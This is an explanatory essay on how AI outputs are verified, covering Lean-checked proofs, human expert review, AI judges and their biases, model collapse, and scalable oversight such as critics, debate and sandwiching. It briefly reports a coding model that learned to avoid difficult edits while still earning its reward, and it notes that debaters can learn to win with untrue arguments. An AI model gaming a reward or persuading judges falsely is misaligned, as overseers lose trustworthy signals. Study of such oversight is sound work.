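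How much to trust a manuscript depends on whether a computer has checked it. About 42% of the main results had a computer-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and Tom's Hardware puts the number at 300. A mistake in the logic of those proofs is very unlikely. The other results rest on ordinary written arguments. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned some of these could contain errors, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable and some to be wrong, possibly badly.

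The first errors were found within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated one argument and, with it, a construction that two other papers relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three papers and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding them.

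Proofs without a Lean version need expert readers. In February, OpenAI had attempted ten research problems set by leading mathematicians, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such work is hard to verify without expert review. The October release gave experts much more to read. In November, a committee of five physicists was still deciding what to do with an OpenAI model's 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

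### What people still do

A complete Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, but a person still has to confirm that those definitions match what mathematicians mean by the terms. Similarly, the function for counting working days could pass every test and still give wrong answers if the engineer had forgotten that Scotland and England have different public holidays.

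A related problem affected OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI released the solution in September. The model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably isn't fatal, but it took mathematicians to find it after a computer had verified the proof.

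Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, plans for this kind of gap in its collection of open problems. A program checks each proposed solution first, but according to *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

Automatic checkers also need people to repair them. When Cursor's Composer learned to avoid difficult edits, the engineers could not have learned this from the training reward, because the model was earning it. To find such a fault, a person must know what the work should look like, just as an evaluator must. But while an evaluator's judgment covers a single output, one repair corrects the reward for every later attempt.

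So far, people have chosen most of the tasks, which also takes judgment. In an example from Bisht and colleagues, a system can search for a solid-state battery material that conducts well, but battery scientists have to decide whether conductivity currently matters more than ease of manufacture. Bisht and colleagues worry that researchers will drift towards whatever is easy to score. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.6%.

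AI models may be starting to choose their own problems, at least in mathematics. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model generated some of the questions in the October release. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

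A proof checker also can't be used to determine whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. After the August announcement, the mathematician Fournier-Facio objected in Scientific American that OpenAI's publicity seemed to overlook two recent papers by people that had already made progress on one of the ten problems. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thinks such questions will occupy his colleagues for a long time. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he warns that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them, and that mathematicians will have to decide which ones matter.

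All this weakens Al-Dahle's argument as it applies to mathematics and programming. If all mathematicians stopped grading AI output, models could still get better at proving theorems in Lean, but people would be less able to find out what the theorems mean and to notice when a system is proving the wrong ones.

### Whether the skill carries over

Verifiable rewards would matter much more for law or medicine if training a model to prove theorems also made it better in those fields. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from DeepSeek's R1, which Guo and colleagues tested after each stage of training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in the last two columns, measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests over another model's.

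| Training stage | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on checkable reasoning tasks | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After it | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before the last stage, which added preference rewards | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After it | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training on checkable tasks added 15 points in mathematics, but on everyday requests it raised one score slightly and lowered the other. The preference rewards barely affected mathematics but added 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard. Some of that gain may have arisen because the reward model and the AI judge give high scores to similar kinds of answers, and R1 is old by the standards of this field. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that improving a model's mathematical skill also gives it good judgment.

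OpenAI has claimed broader transfer. In July 2025 one of its experimental models scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language with no proof checker. A month earlier, Tao had thought this out of reach, partly because training on long proofs would take too much marking: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Three former medallists marked the finished proofs, but OpenAI evidently hadn't needed large numbers of such markers for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* also reports a researcher's statement that the same training system had helped produce ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest.

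The contest is weak evidence because a program scores the entries, whereas the proofs are better evidence because no simple program can mark an argument in prose. But OpenAI kept its method secret, so outsiders can't tell from the result whether the skill carried over from checkable tasks or OpenAI found a way to reward proofs directly. Two members of the team told Scientific American that judging what is correct won't be easy on broader tasks.

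The October manuscripts suggest that a model can prove a result without explaining it well. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Others were kinder, and Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than the model's previous efforts. But a proof checker doesn't measure clarity, so training mainly with one would not have encouraged a model to write clearly.

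Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that had not yet appeared, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, the part of the work that tests and error messages can check. The papers' original authors then judged the agents' research and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

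Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. But these researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they were about as well qualified to evaluate the work as anyone, and few developers could hire such people for every task. Kirgis and colleagues could learn little about whether the research was good from the fact that its code ran without errors.

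## AI systems as judges

When a program can't score an answer and experts would cost too much, developers often have a language model grade it. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early attempt to build a specialised AI judge, spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or four cents each. At Mercor's advertised average rate, an hour of a professional's time costs as much as about 2,800 of these judgments.

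### From written principles to rewards

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described the best-known early use of a model as a judge in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a chatbot that avoided harmful answers without paying people to label thousands of them, so they gave a model a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The model answered provocative requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, and was then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model read pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These picks replaced human comparisons about harm in training the reward model, although people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and everything after the comparison works as it does in RLHF.

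A developer can now turn almost any capable model into a judge by describing the task in its instructions. For the liability clause, the instructions would contain the customer's request, the draft, the lawyer's rubric and the form the verdict should take, such as yes or no for each criterion. A program then adds up the points.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguishes between comparing two answers and scoring one. Comparing answers reveals finer differences, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Scoring 16 drafts of a clause takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120. Scores are less stable than comparisons when the judge model changes, because the new model may use the scale differently.

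Developers can train a reward model on an AI judge's comparisons, or use its scores directly as rewards, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their medical experiments. They can also filter outputs, discarding those that score badly and training the model to imitate the rest. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes reward modelling and filtering as established uses of AI judges. It focuses on judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict, such as looking up the statute a clause cites instead of relying on what they learned in training.

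*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) is an example from Chinese criminal law. A small model from the Qwen family picked out case facts that affect the sentence, a larger Qwen model rated the result from 1 to 10, and training used the rating as a reward. To choose the judge, the researchers had three legal experts rate the small model's output for 200 cases. The larger Qwen model's ratings followed the experts' more closely than GPT-4o's did, possibly because GPT-4o had seen less Chinese legal text. The researchers compared ratings using correlations, which would not reveal a judge that put outputs in the right order but scored them all too generously.

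### How closely AI judges match experts

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews research from 2023 in which strong AI judges matched people's preferences on everyday chat more than 80% of the time. InstructGPT's human evaluators agreed with one another less often, though on different requests. AI judges' results in specialised subjects are more mixed.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared AI systems' answers to questions from patient care, and leading models then made the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but ranked the others differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the specialists, with average correlations of 0.467 and 0.267, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A panel that combined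 several models had a correlation of −0.067. The models' comparisons also produced wider margins of victory than the specialists' did. Such a judge might be adequate for a hospital that only wants to know which system is best, but a developer who trains a model on its judgments needs the middle of the ranking to be right too.

Researchers are adopting AI judges in medicine much faster than they are checking them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies that used them in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that, across 49 such studies, the median number of people validating the judge was three. Thirteen studies listed no human validators, and only one of the 49 judges was in actual use.

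The evidence from law is mixed as well. *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests whether models can write the judgments of appeal courts, compared its AI judge with four legal experts on 50 cases. Rank correlations were 0.770 for the consistency of the verdict, 0.710 for logical reasoning, 0.630 for the application of the law and 0.453 for consistency with the facts. The kappa was 0.452 for whether the appeal court would overturn the earlier decision. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which seems generous because the figure is just above the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) describes as fair. The second paper used open models to judge whether extracts from European Court of Human Rights cases explained the outcomes. The models reached fair agreement with an expert at best, and they often disagreed with one another about the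 same document. The test covered 30 documents, which is too few to conclude much more.

Some tests of AI judges are partly circular. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested an AI judge of code quality on 54 software projects, but experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39, so most of the measured agreement is between two models. The paper discloses this, and the shortcut is understandable because experts' time is scarce. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business decisions, describes a related problem: once the original experts are no longer available, adding a new model to the comparison means repeating the whole study with new experts.

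### Order, length and familiarity

AI judges have biases unrelated to the subject they are judging. In the 2023 research on MT-Bench, judges often preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-4, the most consistent of them, gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped only about two-thirds of the time. Developers can reduce this bias by asking for a verdict in each order and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. Claude and GPT-3.5 also preferred a longer version of an answer more than 90% of the time when the extra text added no information. Those models are now old, and some later judges do better. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues found that their models chose the first answer 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

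Judges also favour their own output. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that traces the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, so a judge can also favour other models that write similarly. Using a judge from a different company may therefore not remove this bias.

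An AI judge can be very consistent without being accurate, so a developer who checks only for consistency can mistake a poor judge for an excellent one. One study in the same review used two small AI judges whose scores hardly varied across repeated tests but correlated only weakly with a human panel's scores.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Even a biased AI judge is useful if the developer can measure its bias and correct for it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much expert labour this can save when a developer measures a model's accuracy.

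Suppose a lawyer checks 1,000 randomly chosen clauses written by a model and accepts 900. An AI judge can check a million more at little cost, but it may accept too many or too few. The developer therefore has the judge check the lawyer's 1,000 clauses too, and uses the difference between their pass rates to correct the judge's pass rate on the million.

This correction is itself uncertain, because it rests on 1,000 clauses. It is precise if the judge's verdicts closely follow the lawyer's, and imprecise if they don't. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which here means the lawyer's verdicts. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best possible weighting of the two sources, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is the variance from the lawyer's labels alone multiplied by

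1 − ρ²

The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the truth, so the lawyer's labels only have to account for the remaining 1 − ρ². Since the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the developer needs only 1 − ρ² times as many labels to get the same precision as without the judge.

| Correlation ρ | ρ² | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
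|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 750 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 190 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. In the example, 90 of the 100 clauses are sound and 10 are defective. The judge is also right 90% of the time, so it makes ten mistakes. At best, it finds all ten defective clauses and wrongly rejects ten sound ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the developer still needs 556 labels. If it misses five defective clauses and wrongly rejects five sound ones, ρ² is only 0.20 and the developer needs about 800. As the model's errors become rarer, the best-case ρ² approaches 0.5.

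A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will rank models correctly. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. In the worst case, it could rank them in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. Leading models usually differ by only a few points.

An AI judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose the judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions are used as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. Model A matches the key on 95 questions, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, but model B matches it on only 85. A model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge got wrong. In a real test, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters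 supplied the answer key for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It was right 79% of the time, but scoring against its answers put the ten best models badly out of order.

On MMLU and on MT-Bench's chat comparisons, no judge reduced the number of labels needed by more than half unless it was grading a far weaker model, and the reduction was often much smaller. Judges saved more labels when they gave a probability instead of a plain verdict, but still no more than half for models about as good as the judge.

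The limit disappears if the judge is clearly better at judging than the model is at the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels from 1,000 to 250. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds bounds on the judge's error rates into the calculation. That can help if the developer knows those rates in advance, although they may change from one model to the next.

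Dorner and colleagues' result is about measuring a model, not about how many labels are needed to train one. A judge whose average score is wrong can still be useful for training, as long as it usually prefers the better answer.

### When a model can learn from its own checks

A developer without any labels might have a model grade its own output and train it on the answers it approves. People usually justify this by saying that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song and colleagues measured this idea with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers.

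Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and when it checks them, it keeps 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right and 36 wrong. Accuracy is 50% among the kept answers, up from 40%, so the gap is 10 points, and training the model to imitate the kept answers can improve it by about that much. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. The model can improve this way only while its checks still separate right answers from wrong ones.

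Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from three families, using 128 answers to each question. In mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Larger models removed a larger share of their errors when they used the steadier methods of checking. The results on two other tasks depended on what a check required.

- **Sudoku.** On small 4 × 4 puzzles, the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 9%, and its own checks raised that by 17 points. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2% and gained nothing, although checking a finished sudoku takes much less work than solving one.
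- **Trivia.** The gap stayed below one point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. To recognise the right answer, a model mostly had to know it already.

Legal work includes both kinds of task. Checking that a contract's cross-references lead to the right clauses is like checking a sudoku. Noticing that a negligence exception is missing is closer to trivia, because nothing would prompt a model to look for the exception if it hasn't learned the rule. Such gaps in knowledge would also explain why the judges in RubricBench did much better with human rubrics than with their own.

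Repeating the process brought little further benefit. In mathematics the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers also became less varied. Training made the models more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and so trained themselves not to produce them.

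These models date from 2024 and had no search engine or other tools, so the numbers are out of date. But a model that checks its answers only against its own knowledge still adds no new information, and a larger model would probably have the same problem with facts it never learned.

### Retraining on output that a judge approved

A better-informed judge can supply information the model lacks. Researchers have studied this mainly as a remedy for model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when developers train models on model output.

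Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good such a judge has to be. In their simplest case, a model labels items with one of two labels and gets a share p of them wrong. The judge keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the new model ends up entirely right if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

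and entirely wrong if p is above that threshold. The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. The model that kept 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones would sit exactly on the threshold, since 1/(1 + 0.6/0.9) is 60%, the same as its error rate. If its check kept only 30% of wrong answers, the threshold would rise to 75%. Without any filter it is 50%. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still be good enough, but as with evaluators' detection rate, a small difference near the threshold decides what the new model learns.

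Feng and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 examples to estimate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard calculation in linear algebra. A second model, trained on 10 million of the first one's unfiltered answers, did worse than the first. When a perfect judge filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The first model had often generated a nearly correct answer but ranked a worse one higher. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was within 1% of the truth for 60% of problems, but its top-ranked answer was that accurate for only 19%.

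They also filtered news summaries that Llama 2 had written. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the summaries it selected worked about as badly as training on a random selection, while Llama 2's own selection produced a better model. Llama 2's selection probably favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. So a developer can't assume that a stronger model will be a better judge, and has to test it on the output it will judge.

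Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, used a simple statistical model to study what happens when a developer repeats the filtering and retraining many times. The judge in their model has its own estimate of the truth and accepts only data close enough to it. In a single round, this filtering makes the trained model's estimates less erratic but also pulls them towards the judge's estimate. If the judge is nearly right, the first effect is larger and the trained model improves. Over many rounds, however, the trained model converges on the judge's estimate, and making the judge stricter only speeds up the convergence.

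Suppose the ideal liability clause has 100 words, the model writes 60, and the judge thinks 120 is best. If each round closes half the distance to the judge's preference, the clauses grow to 90 words, then 105, then about 113, and eventually approach 120. The error shrinks from 40 words to 5 in two rounds, then grows to nearly 20. The developer could not tell from the judge's scores to stop after the second round, because the scores keep rising.

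Yi and colleagues also trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, keeping the 10% that a judge rated most realistic. On a quality score where lower is better, the best retrained model reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real images. The judge had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections passed on much of what it had learned from them. Judges trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and some made the model worse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern when a reward model did the filtering. Models improved at first and then declined when every round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount from round to round usually kept them improving for longer.

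If an AI model that judges legal work finished training before a statute changed, it could make every model that learns from it worse at that point of law, even while improving their drafting in general. The developer would need a lawyer, or a judge model with access to the new statute, to correct the error.

### Mistakes that models share

A majority vote among several AI judges corrects fewer mistakes when the judges tend to make the same ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce, given each model's accuracy. AI judges gave higher scores to models that were similar to them by this measure. Across more than 100 models with published parameters, the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when different companies had built them.

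Other studies also find that models share mistakes, but they differ on whether models from the same developer share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested preference judgments, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. The average correlation between the errors of its ten main judges was 0.21.

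Even a correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors greatly reduces the value of a panel. If ten judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have this correlation, averaging their verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging those of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges helps little, because even an unlimited number would reduce error less than five independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

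Building the judge differently may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge made for applying rubrics. The language models made nearly all the same errors that one decision model had made with confidence. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

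The preference for similar output also affects how companies measure their own progress. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also noted that its own models had made the ratings. A steady bias in those ratings would make both figures too high but could not easily explain so large a rise. Independent people could check the 26% figure by rating a sample of the same work.

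### Where AI judges do better than people

People make many mistakes too, and an AI judge only has to do better than whoever would otherwise do the job. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, human readers did worse than chance. On the harder restaurant-review task, crowdworkers' labels were slightly less useful for training than an AI model's.

Some studies have also compared AI judges with experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. The AI judge matched an individual expert's verdict 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. It agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. One medical study in the scoping review, which involved two human experts, reported agreement of 98.43% for its AI judge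 and 86.50% for people. According to the review, such figures are not directly comparable between studies.

An AI judge that agrees with the majority of experts more often than a single expert does can reasonably replace that expert in routine grading, but it has not necessarily learned anything the experts don't know. Averaging many people's views removes individual mistakes, and a judge trained on a lot of human writing may benefit in the same way. If most experts miss a defect, a judge that also misses it will be scored as correct, because the test measures agreement with the majority.

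Judges are also improving. Song and colleagues found that a stronger checker produced larger gains from the same model's answers, but that the same checker had more trouble finding a stronger model's errors. Judges therefore have to improve along with the models they grade. A developer can improve a judge faster by giving it a search engine, a reference answer or an expert's rubric, any of which might make it accurate enough that the limit on label savings no longer applies.

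Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to people. If the majority verdict of crowdworkers is right less often than the model, even an unlimited supply of their verdicts can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. As models improve, this will be true of more human evaluators, and cheap human labels will lose their value just as a weak AI judge's labels do.

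## Helping people judge work they could not do themselves

When a model is right more often than the people who grade it, its developer can hire more skilled evaluators or help the ones it has, usually with another AI model. Such help is attractive because people don't have time to check everything models now produce, and much of it is harder to judge than before.

### More output per reviewer

Programming shows what happens to checking when output grows quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

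The company reached its target after ten months. By then developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from that review | 39% | 21% |
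| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

If the figures in the first column still held in early 2025, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the paper calls essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of review quality because it includes bad code that was approved, and the company had also begun approving some changes automatically. Reverts are better evidence because they come after merging, but a team only reverts a change when somebody notices a problem, so an undiscovered security hole affects neither number. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

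Other studies suggest that reviewers' attention has become uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations. Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%, or to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. The review rate for AI-written changes in general was typically 8 percentage points lower than for other changes, but weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Yet in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four out of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people.

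### Critiques, debates and smaller questions

More reviewers would help with the volume of work only if they could tell whether it was right. Scalable oversight is an attempt to replace questions that evaluators can't answer with ones they can.

Suppose a layperson has to judge the draft that caps all of a supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, and sees nothing wrong with it. A second model writes a critique that quotes the words "all liability", points out that they include injuries caused by negligence, and cites the section of the statute that forbids such a limit. She looks up the section, compares it with the draft and rejects the clause. She could check the critique's specific claim even though she would never have noticed the missing exception herself.

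A critic can be useful without finding every error. In the earlier example of fluent wrong answers, a critic that raised the detection rate from 20% to 40% would make the trained model nearly always right instead of nearly always wrong. But it would not help catch errors that the critic and the graded model share.

OpenAI built the best-known critic, CriticGPT, in 2024, training it with RLHF to find bugs in code that models had written. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), people who used it caught more bugs than people without help. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT also did better than individual people, and that people working with it did no better than it did alone. The paper also mentions that a critic that reports more real bugs tends to report more imaginary ones, and somebody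 has to tell them apart.

If the layperson can't tell whether a critique is right, another model could criticise the critique. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues developed this idea into debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. For the liability clause, a debate might run like this:

1. The first debater says the clause is valid, because English law lets businesses cap what they owe one another.
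2. The second says it is defective, because it also caps liability for injuries.
3. The first replies that the clause only concerns commercial losses.
4. The second quotes the words "all liability".

The judge started with a question about English contract law and now mostly has to read two words in the draft. In training, the developer rewards whichever debater convinces the judge. Supporters hope this makes honesty the winning strategy, because a lie should be harder to defend against a capable opponent than to expose. But that depends on the judge, since debaters will learn to use any kind of argument that judges reliably fall for, whether or not it is true.

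The third kind of help splits a task into parts. Take the sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, the second in 1911, for physics." It makes three claims: that she won two, that the second came in 1911, and that it was for physics. The sentence is accurate only if all three are, and an evaluator can look up each one separately. The third is false, because the 1911 prize was for chemistry.

Small mistakes add up when work is split into many parts. An evaluator who judges each part correctly 95% of the time will get all ten parts of a longer passage right only about 60% of the time. Splitting also doesn't help evaluators find omissions, because a missing exception isn't in any of the parts.

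When no single expert can judge a whole task, developers can divide it among different experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does this with labels that only rule out a wrong answer. Suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will pick the excluded answer about a third of the time. If it picks excluded answers on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%, even though nobody has identified any of the right answers.

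### Non-experts scored against experts

Researchers can only test whether a method helps people judge work beyond their own ability if somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test that became known as sandwiching. It uses a model that is better at a subject than the non-experts who supervise it, but experts can still check its work. The non-experts try to reach the right answers with the model's help, and researchers score them against the experts' answers, which the non-experts can't see.

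Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, in which people who could question a chatbot did better on two sets of hard questions than either people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data for the factual questions and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a less encouraging explanation for the better scores, which is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

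A person who answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest can score higher than the model alone without catching any of its reasoning errors. If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% of the others right, together they score 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). This advantage disappears as models learn the facts that people know.

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few of their participants would know, namely contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Talking to the model made them more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting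 all of the model's answers.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were right more often than the others, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The second study gave people more time and better pay. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of model-written questions that might help them check the answer. Those who received the list scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. The research made both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. People seem to have counted any confirmed detail in an answer as support for its conclusion, a form of confirmation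 bias.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output and also scored 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group of ten is too small to prove that seeing the answers held the others back, but its top scores show that a good researcher could have caught many of the errors.

### Why a person can make an accurate model worse

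A person who reviews a model's answers helps by correcting wrong ones and does harm by rejecting right ones. As models improve, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to reject by mistake. A reviewer who consistently rejects 5% of right answers, for example, will reject more of them in total as the model gets more answers right.

| Model's accuracy alone | Points lost by rejecting right answers | Share of wrong answers she must correct to break even |
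|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.75 | 15% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 45% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 95% |

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from many fields in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the pairs usually outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was the stronger partner, but usually fell short of the AI when it was stronger. Working together made decisions less accurate but improved performance in creating content. The average loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

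*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, reports that AI systems can do better at complex medical reasoning than people who have access to the same systems. Many participants in the underlying studies had never used an advanced AI system, so practice might narrow the gap. The studies also leave out much of what doctors do, such as deciding what to ask a patient.

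### Human judges of AI debates

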